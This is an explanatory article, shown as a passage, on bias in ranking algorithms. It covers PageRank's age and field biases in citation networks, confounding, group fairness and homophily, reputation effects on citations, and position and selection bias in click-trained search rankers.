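# Bias in algorithmic ranking and its parallels with bias in machine learning

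## What it means for a ranking to be biased

A ranking algorithm puts items in order so that people can look at the top few and skip the rest. Search engines rank web pages, shops rank products, universities rank applicants, and public leaderboards rank AI models. A ranking is biased when something other than the quality it is meant to measure systematically moves items up or down.

A well-known case is the paper that reported the first direct observation of gravitational waves, published in *Physical Review Letters* in February 2016. At the end of that year, PageRank, the algorithm Google built its search engine on, ranked it 12,482nd among the papers in the American Physical Society's journals. A version of PageRank that corrects for the age of papers, introduced in *Identification of milestone papers through time-balanced network centrality* (2016), ranked it 16th. Mariani and Lü (2020),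 in *Network-based ranking in social systems*, used these two figures to warn against taking an algorithm's ranking at face value.

PageRank scores a paper by how often a random reader who keeps following references would land on it, so a new paper that has had little time to attract references can score low. *Ranking in evolving complex networks* (Liao, Mariani and colleagues, 2017) reports that, among 593,443 papers, a ten-month-old paper on gravitational waves ranked 12,277th by PageRank, 1,763rd by citation count, and 17th after a correction for age. The corrected score was 28.6 standard deviations above the average for papers of similar age. The paper's PageRank position was in the top 2.1 percent, but people read rankings from the top, and someone reading one paper a day would need more than 33 years to reach it.

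The number that an algorithm gives each paper is its *score*. The property that people want the ranking to reflect, here a paper's importance to physics, is the *target*. Nobody can observe the target directly, and Mariani and Lü grant that nobody can say exactly which place the paper deserved. So the algorithm uses a *proxy*, something that people can count, here citations, which Liao and colleagues call a "rough proxy" for impact. Age is a *confounding factor* because it shifts the score but isn't part of importance.

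The 16th place depends on the assumption that the papers of every period are about equally good on average, which nobody can check against the target, so it isn't the paper's true place either. 16th is preferable to 12,482nd because it fits what physicists think of the paper, and they agree on this paper about as much as they ever do.

### Where the order comes from

Zehlike, Yang and Stoyanovich (2021), in *Fairness in Ranking*, a survey, define a ranking as a permutation of n items. If τ(i) is the item in place i and s is the score, then sorting by score gives

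s(τ(1)) ≥ s(τ(2)) ≥ … ≥ s(τ(n)).

The sorting itself is trivial. Bias nearly always comes in earlier, with whatever produces the scores.

Some rankings use a formula that a person wrote down. Citation count and PageRank, for example, each apply a fixed formula to a network of links. Whoever chooses the formula also chooses the proxy for what the ranking is meant to measure, and anyone can look at the formula to see what raises a score.

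Other rankings come from a model trained on records of behaviour, such as which search results people clicked or how past students did in their degrees. Developers fit a function that predicts those records with as little error as possible, then use it to score new items. Nobody picks the weights by hand, so a chance pattern in the records can affect the scores. Zehlike and colleagues give a toy example with eight university applicants, six of whom are in the training data. Among those six, the men happen to outrank the women, so the model learns to use sex as a predictor. It then places one of the two remaining applicants, a man, above the other, a woman with the better true score.

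A language model can also produce a ranking when someone simply asks it to choose. *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues, 2026) gave models a research question and ten candidate papers and asked for the single best one. Each candidate came with its title, abstract, journal or conference, citation count, and its authors' affiliations and h-indices (an author has an h-index of 20 if 20 of their papers have at least 20 citations each). This set-up has no formula for quality, and the model outputs no score. We can still treat the probability that the model names a given paper as that paper's score, and the other terms used for score-based rankings then apply.

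### Two meanings of confounding

In the gravitational-wave case, the causes look like this, with each arrow running from a cause to its effect:

quality → citations ← age

Better papers collect more citations, but so do older papers, whatever their quality. Suppose a 20-year-old paper has gained 5 citations a year, for a total of 100, and a one-year-old paper has 30. A ranking by citations puts the older paper first, although the newer one has gained citations six times as fast.

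People who work on ranking call age a confounding factor here, and Mariani and Lü use the phrase for any similar factor that biases a ranking. The term is narrower in causal inference, the part of statistics concerned with the effects of interventions, where a *confounder* is a common cause of two quantities that creates or distorts the association between them. *Causal Inference in Recommender Systems* (2023) uses the standard terms, "fork" for the structure in which a common cause affects two quantities and "collider" for a common effect. In the diagram above, citations are a collider and age has no arrow into quality, so age is not strictly a confounder there. But age does change what a citation count indicates about quality. Of two papers with 100 citations each, the younger is probably better.

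Xu, Mariani and colleagues (2020), in *Unbiased evaluation of ranking metrics reveals consistent performance*, ran into a real fork. They wanted to know which ranking algorithms are best at finding great papers in high-energy physics, so they took a list of 310 milestone papers that experts had selected and counted how many of them each algorithm put in its top 1 percent. The trouble was that the experts' choices were mostly old. When Xu and colleagues split all the papers by date into 40 equally large groups, 230 of the 310 milestones fell into the oldest group. That gives a different diagram:

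score ← age → place on the experts' list

An algorithm that gives high scores to old papers will agree with this list of milestone papers even if it can't tell good papers from bad ones. Xu and colleagues demonstrated this by sorting the papers by age alone, oldest first. The top 1 percent of the resulting ranking contained 70 percent of the milestones, more than any of the actual ranking algorithms placed there.

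Even within statistics the definition has needed some repair. VanderWeele and Shpitser (2013), in *On the definition of a confounder*, start from the traditional one, which counts any prior variable that goes along with both the supposed cause and the outcome. This lets in too much. A variable can go along with both because one hidden factor links it to the cause and a second, unrelated hidden factor links it to the outcome. Adjusting for such a variable creates a bias where there was none. They therefore begin with confounding itself. It is absent, given a set of variables S, when

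Y_a ⊥ A | S,

which means that among cases with the same S, the outcome a case would have had under any level a of the cause is independent of the level A that it actually got. A confounder is then a member of some set S that achieves this and that has no smaller part that would do the job.

Confounders in this strict sense matter a great deal for rankings that learn from clicks. Suppose somebody wants to measure how much a high position, by itself, makes people look at a search result. *Unconfounded Propensity Estimation for Unbiased Ranking* (2023) treats relevance, which the ranking is meant to capture, as the confounder, because search engines already put relevant results near the top. One remedy is an experiment that assigns results to positions regardless of their relevance.

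The two senses can also overlap. If older papers really were better on average, say because journals used to print fewer of them, the first diagram would gain an arrow from age to quality. Age would then be a strict confounder of quality and citations, and a correction that made all periods equal would remove some true information along with the distortion. Similarly, a language model that often picks papers from famous laboratories may be reacting to the names, or those laboratories may write papers that answer the question better. Jinadu and colleagues point out that a correlation can't separate these two explanations, so they kept each title and abstract unchanged and varied only the details that carry prestige.

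Whether a factor is a nuisance depends on what the ranking is meant to measure. Jinadu and colleagues call a model's choice of paper biased if prestige alone changes it when the user asked for the paper that best fits a question. They say the same behaviour would not be bias if the user had asked for highly cited work. Likewise, a paper's age is not a nuisance when papers are ranked by how much influence they have had so far.

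### Bias, error and unfairness

Not every misplaced item is a sign of bias. The definition in NIST's *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (2022) (NIST is the US standards agency) contrasts bias with random error, which may distort any one result but "balances out on the average". A simple model makes the difference plain. Write the score of item i as

s_i = q_i + b_i + e_i,

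where q_i is the target, b_i is the part of the error that depends on something systematic such as age, and e_i is luck, with an average of zero. Item i comes out ahead of item j if the sum

(q_i − q_j) + (b_i − b_j) + (e_i − e_j)

is positive. Averaged over thousands of papers from the 1970s and thousands from the 2010s, the e terms vanish and the gap between the b terms stays. An error that raises every score by the same amount cancels out of the sum, so it would spoil a measurement but does no harm to a ranking.

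It also follows that one paper can't prove a bias. The gravitational-wave paper's rank might just have been bad luck. The evidence against PageRank is how it treats new papers in general. *Quantifying and suppressing ranking bias in a large citation network* (2017) describes a bias towards old papers and another that depends on the scientific field.

Outside statistics, "bias" more often means that a system treats some group of people unfairly. *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* (Danks and London, 2017) covers both uses with one neutral definition, "deviation from a standard". The standard may be statistical, such as the true value of a quantity, or moral. A ranking can meet one standard and violate the other, as the example of applicants from Zehlike and colleagues' survey shows. Each applicant's score is the sum of their school grades and two test results, each on a scale from 1 to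 5. The top four get an interview. The last column is an addition to their example.

| Applicant | Sex | Score | Score with early bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | man | 14 | 14 |
| B | man | 12 | 12 |
| C | woman | 11 | 11 |
| D | man | 10 | 10 |
| E | woman | 8 | 10.5 |
| F | woman | 7 | 7 |
| G | man | 6 | 8.5 |
| H | woman | 4 | 4 |

If the plain score is exactly what the university cares about, sorting by it matches the target order perfectly. The interviews then go to three men and one woman, although half of the applicants are women. A university that wants *proportional representation*, where each group's share of the top places equals its share of all applicants, would call this unfair and interview E instead of D.

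Now suppose that a clerk adds 2.5 points to every application that arrived in the first week, and that only E's and G's did. E overtakes D, and the interviews go to two men and two women. The ranking meets the university's standard of fairness, and the bonus went to one man and one woman, but D has lost an interview because D's application arrived after the first week.

With real data it is harder to tell which of the two problems a ranking has. In 2015 the average score on the maths part of the SAT, the American college entrance test, was 428 for Black test-takers, 457 for Latino, 534 for white and 598 for Asian test-takers. People who believe that the test measures ability accurately will say that a ranking by SAT score matches the target, and that any unfairness lies in earlier schooling. People who believe that the groups are equally able will say that the test is distorted, and that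 the ranking is wrong as well as unfair. Zehlike and colleagues describe both positions and note that the disagreement can't be settled with data, because ability is observed only through measurements like the SAT, so one has to make an assumption. Yang and Stoyanovich (2016), in *Measuring Fairness in Ranked Outputs*, warn that rankers often discriminate even though being automatic makes them look objective.

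### Why rankings differ from other predictions

Most work on bias in machine learning concerns classifiers, which give each item a label such as "spam" or "not spam". A classifier can label each item separately, so a mistake on one email doesn't change the labels of the others. In a ranking, any correction that raises some items lowers others, including items whose scores had nothing wrong with them. If the gravitational-wave paper alone had moved from 12,482nd to 16th, 12,466 other papers would each have dropped one place.

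People's attention falls off steeply as they go down a ranked list, and one common formula gives third place half the weight of first. A tiny difference in score can therefore lead to a large difference in how many people see an item. Even when two items are equally good, one has to be placed above the other, and readers will take the higher one to be better.

Rankings are usually made by scoring each item and then sorting by score. Singh, Kash and Ohannessian (2026) proved in *Scoring Is Not Enough* that no method of scoring items one at a time can always reach the best balance between usefulness to the reader and fairness between groups. Scoring handles usefulness well because usefulness is a sum over items, but fairness depends on which other items are in the list. Suppose a list has one item from group X and two from group Y, all equally relevant. The order Y, X, Y shares attention most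 evenly, but a fixed score gives both Y items the same number, so it can't put one above the X item and the other below it. Adding random noise to the scores doesn't solve this in general. Singh and colleagues got much closer to the best balance by first estimating relevance without regard to fairness, and then searching over possible orders of the whole list.

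## How age, field and group shape rankings built from links

The gravitational-wave paper ranked so low because of how PageRank turns references into scores. Sergey Brin and Larry Page, the founders of Google, introduced the algorithm for web pages in 1998. It gives a link from an important page more weight than a link from an obscure one. The same calculation works for any *network*, a set of items (*nodes*) with links between them, such as scientific papers linked by their references.

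For a collection of N papers, the scores solve the equation

p = αPp + (1 − α)v.

Here p is the list of all the scores, which add up to 1. P is a table with a row and a column for every paper. If paper j cites paper i, the entry P_ij is 1/k_j, where k_j is the number of references in j. Otherwise P_ij is 0. The list v holds the value 1/N for every paper, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that whoever runs the algorithm picks.

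The two terms describe what a random reader does. With probability α, the reader follows a randomly chosen reference from the current paper, which is the term αPp. Otherwise the reader opens a random paper from the collection, which is the term (1 − α)v. How often the reader lands on a paper depends on how often the reader lands on the papers that cite it, so the scores appear on both sides of the equation. A computer can solve it by starting with equal scores and recalculating them from the right-hand side until they stop changing.

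A reader who follows references from paper to paper would get stuck at one that has none. Liao and colleagues describe one common fix, which is to send the reader to a random paper.

On average, the reader follows α/(1 − α) links before jumping, which is 5.67 links for Brin and Page's α of 0.85 and one link for an α of 0.5. People who rank papers usually set α to 0.5, partly because researchers check the references of a paper that interests them but rarely the references of those references.

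### Three equal papers

Suppose there are three papers and they are equally good. Paper 1 came out first and has no references, paper 2 cites paper 1, and paper 3 cites both. With α = 0.5 the equation becomes

p₁ = ½(p₁/3 + p₂ + p₃/2) + 1/6
p₂ = ½(p₁/3 + p₃/2) + 1/6
p₃ = ½(p₁/3) + 1/6.

The p₁/3 in each line comes from the reader who reaches paper 1, finds no references and jumps to a random paper. The last line gives p₃ = (p₁ + 1)/6, and substituting this into the second line gives p₂ = 5(p₁ + 1)/24. Since the three scores add up to 1, p₁ = 15/33, p₂ = 10/33 and p₃ = 8/33.

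This ranking follows the order of publication, although the three papers are equal in quality. Paper 3 has no citations, so its whole score comes from random jumps. With α = 0.85, the oldest paper's share rises from 45 to 52 percent and the newest paper's falls from 24 to 20 percent.

A plain count of citations (2, 1 and 0) would put the papers in the same order, but in a larger network PageRank favors older papers more than counting does. Every reference points back in time, so a reader who follows references reaches only older papers and can return to recent ones only by a random jump. Liao and colleagues looked at 560,000 physics papers and found that the typical rank of each year's top papers hardly changed until about 1995 under citation counts, but got worse throughout the period under PageRank.

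### Growth, fading and the direction of the bias

The three papers cited everything before them, but real authors are selective and tend to cite what others have already cited. Network researchers call this *preferential attachment*. An item's chance of getting the next link is proportional to the number of links it already has, usually plus a constant C so that items with no links can also get one.

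This alone gives early items a huge advantage. Liao and colleagues reproduce a formula by the physicist Mark Newman for the number of citations a paper can expect,

C(t^(−β) − 1),

where t is the paper's place in the order of publication divided by the total number of papers. For the journals of the American Physical Society (APS), the best fit was C = 6.38 and β = 0.78. With these values, a paper that came out one hundredth of the way through the sequence can expect about 225 citations. One from the halfway point can expect 4.6, and one from nine tenths of the way through can expect half a citation. The papers in this model are all identical apart from their dates.

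Real networks aren't that extreme. On the web, for example, a page's age and its number of links are almost uncorrelated. In *Temporal effects in the growth of networks*, Medo, Cimini and Gualdi (2011) explained this by adding a quantity they call *relevance*. They took all 450,084 papers that the APS published from 1893 to 2009 and divided the citations each paper gained in each successive 91-day window by the number that preferential attachment predicts. If a paper holds 1 percent of all citations and gets 3 percent of the new ones, its relevance is 3.

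Relevance turned out to fall very fast at first. For the papers that ended up with the most citations, it dropped by a factor of 100 in under three years. The authors then built a model in which papers differ in relevance and relevance fades with time. Earlier models had only one of these features, and they tended to give either link counts that were all much alike or a single item that took a large share of all the links. With both features, the expected final number of links is

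exp(T/Ω),

where T is the item's relevance added up over its whole life and Ω is the same for every item.

The date of entry doesn't appear in this formula. If relevance fades fast enough, an old paper and a new one with the same T end up with the same expected count, and counting citations is unfair only to papers that are still collecting them. But the formula holds only if relevance fades to zero, and in the APS data the decline became very slow or stopped after about ten years. Old physics papers keep getting cited, so the result fits them only roughly.

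PageRank is a different matter, because it also depends on who is sending out the links. Mariani, Medo and Zhang (2015), in *Ranking nodes in growing networks*, therefore gave items a second property, *activity*, which is how readily an item creates links of its own. In their model, the chance that a new link goes to item i is proportional to

(k_i + 1) × η_i × f_R(age of i),

where k_i is the number of links i already has, η_i is its *fitness* (its built-in appeal) and f_R is a function that shrinks with age. The chance that item j is the one making the link is proportional to A_j × f_A(age of j), where A_j is j's activity and f_A also shrinks with age. Each function has its own time scale, so an item can go out of fashion long before it stops linking, or the other way round.

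The simulations grew networks of 10,000 nodes. At each step, one new node joined with a link to an existing node, and ten existing nodes made one link each. Because the researchers assigned each node's fitness themselves, they could check a ranking against the true values. Late nodes were as fit as early ones on average, so the nodes at the top of an unbiased ranking should have an average entry position of about 5,000.

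Mariani and colleagues ranked nodes by PageRank and by counting links. When activity and relevance both faded slowly, the top 1 percent were all old nodes under either method. When relevance faded fast but activity still faded slowly, the link count became nearly unbiased, while PageRank gave most of the top places to recent nodes. Old nodes in such a network keep linking to new ones, but new nodes hardly ever link to old ones, so PageRank's random reader moves towards recent nodes and rarely returns to old ones.

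PageRank favours old nodes if relevance outlasts activity and recent nodes if activity outlasts relevance. Mariani and Lü stress that the range between these two biases is narrow. The average entry position of the top 100 nodes is near 5,000 only when relevance and activity fade over similar time scales.

An unbiased ranking may still be a poor one, so Mariani and colleagues also checked how well each score correlated with fitness. In their first model, PageRank never did better than a simple count of links at any combination of time scales, and it came close only where it was unbiased. The comparison was slightly unfair to PageRank, because the importance of the node a link comes from has no effect on how links form in that model, so PageRank has no extra information to use. They then built a second model to suit the algorithm, with 250 very fit nodes that tend to link to other fit nodes.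 In this model, PageRank could do clearly better than the count where it was unbiased, but it still did worse in two large regions where the time scales differed a lot.

In a citation network, a paper's activity, meaning the links it makes, ends on the day it comes out, while its relevance lasts longer, so PageRank must favour old papers. In the APS data, total relevance, which Mariani and colleagues used as an estimate of fitness, had a correlation of 0.19 with PageRank scores and 0.49 with citation counts. This comparison may favour citation counts, because total relevance is itself computed from the citations a paper gains. On Digg, a former social news site where links show which of 190,553 users follow whom, activity and relevance faded at more similar speeds, and the two rankings did almost equally well.

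Before PageRank is used on a growing network, Mariani and colleagues suggest estimating from the data how fast relevance and activity fade, simulating a network with those speeds, and checking whether PageRank recovers the fitness values. This check requires the date of every link and works only where links have a direction. They had not run it on the web. If relevance and activity fade at similar speeds there, that would help explain why PageRank ranked web pages so well.

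### Citing habits

Papers of the same age can also differ in score because of their field. *Quantifying and suppressing ranking bias in a large citation network* covers 18 million papers in 19 fields. The average paper had 6.42 citations overall, 12.63 in Environmental Science and 2.51 in Political Science. A Political Science paper with five times the average for its field has about as many citations as an average Environmental Science paper. Environmental Science also has far more than its share of the top 1 percent of papers by citation count.

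The study attributes these differences to citation practices. Every citation a paper receives is a reference in another paper, so in a field that mostly cites itself, the average number of citations per paper must roughly equal the average number of references to papers in the collection. Longer reference lists therefore raise the field's average citation count, even if the work is no better.

At first sight PageRank ought to fix this. The table P divides each paper's influence by the number of its references, so one citation from a long list is worth less than one from a short list. Take a field that cites only itself, in which every paper has references. Its N_f papers have a combined score S, which satisfies

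S = αS + (1 − α)N_f/N,

and therefore S = N_f/N. The average score is 1/N, the same as in any other field, however long the reference lists are.

In the real data, though, Environmental Science had too many papers at the top under PageRank as well. The study again attributes this to the field's high average citation count, but by the sum above that can't be the full explanation. Other fields may cite environmental papers more than environmental papers cite them, which would bring in score from outside. This is quite possible, because the average paper in the data belongs to 2.7 fields and Environmental Science is one of the smaller ones. Or the scores within the field may be more unequal, which would matter because a field's share of the top 1 percent depends on a few very high scores and hardly at all on its average. The study did find that the spread of PageRank scores differs from field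 to field.

Field and age also interact. Citation count usually favours older papers, yet in most fields the very oldest papers had less than their share of top places, because citing habits were different then. Political Science did badly at nearly every age. The study's explanation is that it is the smallest field in the data and became a separate discipline much later than most others.

### Who links to whom

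Age and field affect link-based rankings through when and how much people link. A group of people can also rank lower because of whom others choose to link to.

Espín-Noboa, Wagner and colleagues (2022), in *Inequality and inequity in network-based ranking and recommendation algorithms*, studied this for PageRank and for Who-to-Follow, Twitter's algorithm for suggesting accounts. Who-to-Follow takes a random walk through the network around a user to find that user's "circle of trust", then recommends accounts connected to the circle. The researchers scored each account by how many users had it among their top ten recommendations.

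Their simulated networks had 2,000 people and about 6,000 links. Everyone belonged to a majority or to a minority, which made up between 10 and 50 percent of the total. The chance that person i links to person j was

h_ij k_j / Σ_l h_il k_l,

where k_j is the number of links j already has and h_ij is the *homophily*, the preference for one's own kind. Homophily runs from 0 to 1. If it is 0.8 within the majority, then majority members give their own group a weight of 0.8 and the minority a weight of 0.2. At 0.5 a group is neutral, and below that it prefers the other group. Nobody in this model has any quality at all, so if one group does better than the other, it has to be because of the pattern of links.

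Espín-Noboa and colleagues distinguish *inequality* among individuals from *inequity* between groups. They measure inequality, the extent to which a few people hold most of the total score, with the Gini coefficient that economists use for incomes. It is 0 if all scores are equal and close to 1 if one person has nearly everything. To measure inequity, they take the minority's share of the places above each cut-off, such as the top 5 or top 10 percent, subtract its share of the whole network, and average these differences. Their standard is proportional representation, and they call a ranking fair if the average is within 0.05 of zero.

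They also separated the causes by switching the mechanisms on and off. Preferential attachment alone produced moderate inequality, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.5, without favoring any group. Homophily produced the inequity between groups. Together, the two mechanisms raised the Gini coefficient to between 0.7 and 0.9.

The minority lost visibility mostly when the majority preferred its own kind, gained visibility when the majority preferred the minority, and got about its fair share when everyone was neutral. The majority's behaviour mattered most. A small calculation (with preferential attachment left out at first) shows why equal homophily on both sides isn't enough for an equal outcome. Let the minority be 20 percent, let both groups have a homophily of 0.8 and let everyone make the same number of links. A majority member then links to the minority with probability

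(0.2 × 0.2)/(0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8) ≈ 0.06,

because the minority is both small and unpopular with the majority. A minority member links to the minority with probability 0.5, as its small size and its members' preference for it cancel out. Overall the minority gets 0.8 × 0.06 + 0.2 × 0.5, or about 15 percent of the links. If people now also favour those who already have links, the minority's share of the next batch falls to about 11 percent.

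Taking a longer shortlist doesn't help much. In the simulations, a group that had too few places in the top 5 percent usually still had too few in the top 80 percent.

Two papers give different advice on how a minority can improve its ranking. *Inequality and inequity* recommends that when the majority keeps to itself, the minority should keep to itself even more. An earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *Homophily influences ranking of minorities in social networks*, advises both groups to link to each other more often. They differ mainly in who has to act. More links from the majority would help the minority, but a minority can only decide about its own links, and any it sends to the majority raise the majority's scores. According to both papers, a minority gains by being more active.

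There is less evidence from real networks. Espín-Noboa and colleagues fitted their model to four of them. Preferential attachment alone best explained the rankings in a citation network and a retweet network, while adding homophily gave the best fit for political blogs and for Wikipedia articles on American politicians. In the Wikipedia network, 15 percent of the articles were about women, and those articles received about 11 percent of the links. Real politicians differ in importance, unlike the simulated people, so this gap alone doesn't prove bias. The model also gives everyone in a group the same preferences, and it divides people only once, into two groups, so it can't represent people who belong to two disadvantaged groups at once.

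### Reputation and connections

Some links go to a paper because of who wrote it. Mariani and Lü list social factors that may affect citations, including how many citations the authors already have, their position in the network of co-authors, and researchers' habit of citing those who cite them. Age and citing habits are fairly clearly separate from quality, but reputation isn't, since people often earn it by doing good work.

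An author's reputation can distort citation counts, especially early in a paper's life. *Reputation and Impact in Academic Careers* (2013) followed 450 highly cited scientists. While a paper still had few citations, its yearly citation rate rose about 66 percent for every tenfold increase in its author's total citations. At that rate, a new paper by a scientist with 10,000 citations would gain citations nearly three times as fast as one by a scientist with 100. For papers that already had many citations, the author's reputation made almost no difference.

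This result fits both the view that reputation is a distortion and the view that it is evidence of quality. The advantage may fade because a famous name gets a new paper noticed only until readers can judge the work for themselves, or because an author's record is a sensible guide to the paper only until then. The study controlled for how many citations a paper already had, but it had no separate measure of the paper's quality. It also covered only very successful scientists, so it is unclear how far the figure applies to others.

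*An Open Review of OpenReview* (2020) gets closer to holding quality fixed. It used a regression to predict which papers a machine-learning conference accepted, based on the reviewers' average score, the last-named author's reputation and whether the paper came from a top-ten institution. At equal reviewer scores, an average reputation was worth an extra 0.16 points from the reviewers, and a very high one was worth 0.29. The effect is small, and the evidence for it is moderate (p = 0.023). Reviewers' scores are a noisy measure of quality, so a chair who relies on an author's record in a close case may be using real information. On the other hand, if reputation had already raised the reviewers' scores, the regression would understate its influence.

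*Influence of Reviewer Interaction Network on Long-term Citations* (2017) suggests the opposite. It looked at submissions to the *Journal of High Energy Physics* and measured an author's reputation by the share of their papers that the journal had accepted. Authors with a high share went through less reviewing, yet their papers were often highly cited, and the study took this as a sign that the review process works well. But reputation may itself inflate citations, so famous authors' papers could look like good choices whether or not they were.

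A better test would be to show readers the same paper under different names, as Jinadu and colleagues did with language models. This could show whether names alone attract citations, but not what to do about it, because a name can affect readers and still be a fair clue to quality.

*Quantifying and suppressing ranking bias* proposes to correct for co-authorship as well, and Mariani and Lü leave open whether to remove social effects from measures of impact. Correcting for age assumes that papers from different years are equally good on average, which most people can accept. Correcting for reputation in the same way would compare papers only with others by similarly famous authors. This would assume that famous authors write no better papers than unknown ones, which few people believe.

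## How clicks mix relevance with position

Search engines and recommender systems learn mostly from clicks, because clicks are cheap and paying people to judge how relevant each result is to each query costs too much at the scale of a search engine. Islam, Vasilaky and Zheleva (2026), in *A Control Function Framework for Mitigating Position Bias in Learning to Rank Systems*, add that clicks sometimes reflect users' preferences better than paid judgements do.

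Clicks are a proxy for relevance, the target. A click shows that a user chose a result, at its position in the list, over the others they had noticed. A missing click is even harder to interpret, because the user may have rejected the result or never looked at it.

### The examination hypothesis

Richardson, Dominowska and Ragno (2007), in *Predicting Clicks*, wanted to estimate how often people would click on new ads in Microsoft's search engine. The chance of a click on an ad drops by as much as 90 percent as the ad moves down the page, so they split it into two parts:

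P(click | item, position) = P(seen | position) × P(click | item, seen).

The *examination hypothesis* treats the probability of a click as the chance that the user looks at the item's position multiplied by the item's relevance, meaning the chance that someone who has seen the item clicks on it. The model assumes that nobody clicks on an item without seeing it, that the chance of seeing an item depends only on its position, and that position makes no further difference once someone has seen the item.

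The effect of an item's position on its clicks is called *position bias*, and *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that it can be larger than the effect of relevance. Suppose 80 percent of users look at the first result and 20 percent look at the fifth. If a weak item that 20 percent of its viewers would click is ranked first, 16 percent of users click it. If a good item that half of its viewers would click is ranked fifth, only 10 percent do. A system that ranks by raw clicks will leave the weak item on top, where it keeps collecting clicks.

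### What people look at and what they click

In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005) tracked the eyes of students using Google to answer ten questions, such as where the tallest mountain in New York is. The 29 students with usable recordings mostly read from top to bottom. They looked at the first two results about equally often and at later ones less. Attention dropped again after about the sixth result, because the rest were visible only after scrolling.

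Although the first two results got about the same attention, the first got far more clicks. Google may have put the better result first, or the top position may attract clicks by itself. To find out which, Joachims and colleagues ran a second phase with 22 new students and altered the results Google returned. One group saw the normal results, another saw the top two swapped, and a third saw the whole list in reverse. None of the students suspected the change. Separate judges rated how relevant the results looked.

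The table counts cases in which a student clicked on exactly one of the top two results and the judges thought one was better than the other.

| List shown | Better result stood | Clicked first only | Clicked second only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's order | first | 19 | 1 |
| Google's order | second | 5 | 2 |
| Top two swapped | first | 15 | 1 |
| Top two swapped | second | 10 | 7 |

Across both lists, students picked the better result in 34 of 36 cases when it appeared first and in 9 of 24 when it appeared second. If position had no effect, the two shares should be about the same. *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2007), the longer journal version of the study, reports that the difference was statistically significant for each list separately (p = 0.003 both times).

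The 2005 paper calls this *trust bias*, meaning that people click on the first result partly because they trust the search engine to have put the best one there. The more careful 2007 version treats the influence of position as shown and trust as a conjecture. The eye-tracking data from the first phase suggest another possible explanation. When students clicked on the first result, they had looked at the second one beforehand only 57 percent of the time. In many of the other cases, they may have taken the first result that looked good enough.

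A large experiment on a major live search engine supports this second explanation. Craswell and Taylor (2008), in *An experimental comparison of click position-bias models*, altered the order of results and compared several models of how clicks change with position. A "cascade" model, in which users read from the top and leave as soon as they find something worthwhile, fitted best for the top places. A model in which attention declines down the list fitted poorly.

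The examination hypothesis fails under either explanation. If people trust the engine, an item's position still affects whether they click on it after they have seen it. If they stop at the first good result, their chance of seeing an item depends on the items above it as well as on its position. The formula is still a useful approximation, but a correction that relies on it inherits its errors.

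The reversed list shows that relevance also affects clicks. The average clicked result was at position 2.66 in the normal group and 4.03 in the reversed group, so students did look further down for better results. But they also settled for worse ones, with the average clicked result ranked 2.10 by the judges in the normal group and 2.45 in the reversed group, where 1 is best. Whether a result gets clicked therefore depends partly on how good the results around it are.

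Clicks are more reliable as comparisons between results. If a user skips the second result and clicks the third, they probably think the third is better. Joachims and colleagues found that such comparisons agreed with the judges 81 percent of the time, while two judges agreed with each other 89.5 percent of the time.

These are small studies of American students, and each student contributed many results pages. The significance tests treat the pages as independent, so the evidence is weaker than a p-value of 0.003 suggests. But the live search engine also showed position effects, and I expect few people in the field doubt that they exist.

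### Items that nobody sees

An item near the bottom of a list gets few clicks, and an item the system never shows gets none, however good it is. The second effect is called *selection bias*. *Unbiased Top-k Learning to Rank with Causal Likelihood Decomposition* (2022) treats it separately from position bias and traces it to limits on how many documents a system can display, such as the size of the screen.

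In the examination hypothesis, selection bias means that P(seen) is zero. The probability of a click is then zero whatever the item's relevance, so clicks contain no information about that relevance, however much data developers collect from the same ranking. Position bias is a milder problem because the item is still sometimes seen. If 1 percent of users see an item, it gets clicks at a hundredth of the full rate, and with enough data developers can still estimate its relevance. The remedy for selection bias in *Policy-Aware Unbiased Learning to Rank for Top-k Rankings* (2020) relies on a ranker that varies its lists at random, so that different items are shown.

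Selection can also mislead developers about the items that do appear. Richardson and colleagues predicted a new ad's click rate partly from the rates of other ads for the same search term. They tried giving more weight to ads with many views, whose rates are more accurate, but the predictions got worse. They attributed this to the ads with many views being better than average, which made them a poor guide to a new ad.

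### Why a good ranker makes bad data

The ranking in use when people clicked is called the *logging policy*. The better it ranks results by relevance, the more strongly position and relevance correlate in the data.

Suppose that 80 percent of users look at the first position and 40 percent look at the second. There are two results, and 60 percent of viewers would click on the better one and 30 percent on the worse one. If the system shows them in random order, an average of 45 percent of viewers click in either position. The click rates are then 36 percent for the first position and 18 percent for the second. Their ratio is 2, the same as the ratio of users who look at each position.

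If a good ranker always puts the better result first, the click rates become 48 and 12 percent, a ratio of 4. Anyone who attributes this ratio to attention alone will conclude that the first position gets four times as much attention as the second. To correct for that, they would multiply the clicks on the second result by four, which would put both results at 48 percent and erase a real difference in relevance.

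*Unconfounded Propensity Estimation for Unbiased Ranking* traces this mistake to a fork:

position ← features of the query and document → click.

A document's features determine both its relevance and where the old ranker places it. The paper uses this to explain why some methods that learn well from clicks on a poor ranker's results do worse with clicks on an industrial ranker's results.

Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025) dispute this explanation in *Unidentified and Confounded?*, pointing out that many of these methods fit relevance and position together, which should already account for the confounding. In the example, if the better result sometimes appears in second place, its click rate falls from 48 to 24 percent, and comparing the two rates gives the correct ratio of 2. They show that the logging policy causes no bias if the model describes users' behaviour perfectly and the data contain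 enough variation to fit it. If the model is wrong, the logging policy can make the errors worse, especially when the errors are related to the items' positions. The cascade results suggest that real click models are at least slightly wrong.

There is little evidence from working search engines. In *Understanding the Effects of the Baidu-ULTR Logging Policy on Two-Tower Models*, de Haan and Hager (2024) used click data from the Chinese search engine Baidu and scored rankings on a scale where 1 is perfect. Their reconstruction of Baidu's ranker scored 0.353, against 0.317 for a random order, so some confounding was likely. But two methods designed to remove it slightly lowered the score of a click-trained model, from 0.375 to 0.369 and 0.366. A model trained on experts' judgements scored 0.539. The results are weak evidence that confounding is harmless, because the reconstructed ranker was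 only a little better than random.

### When the system chooses who sees what

A recommender decides which users see an item as well as where the item stands. Suppose that a shop has two items, and that an old rule shows A mostly on mobile phones and B mostly on desktop computers. The shop's log looks like this:

| Item | Mobile | Desktop | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 clicks from 900 showings (10%) | 2 from 100 (2%) | 92 from 1,000 (9.2%) |
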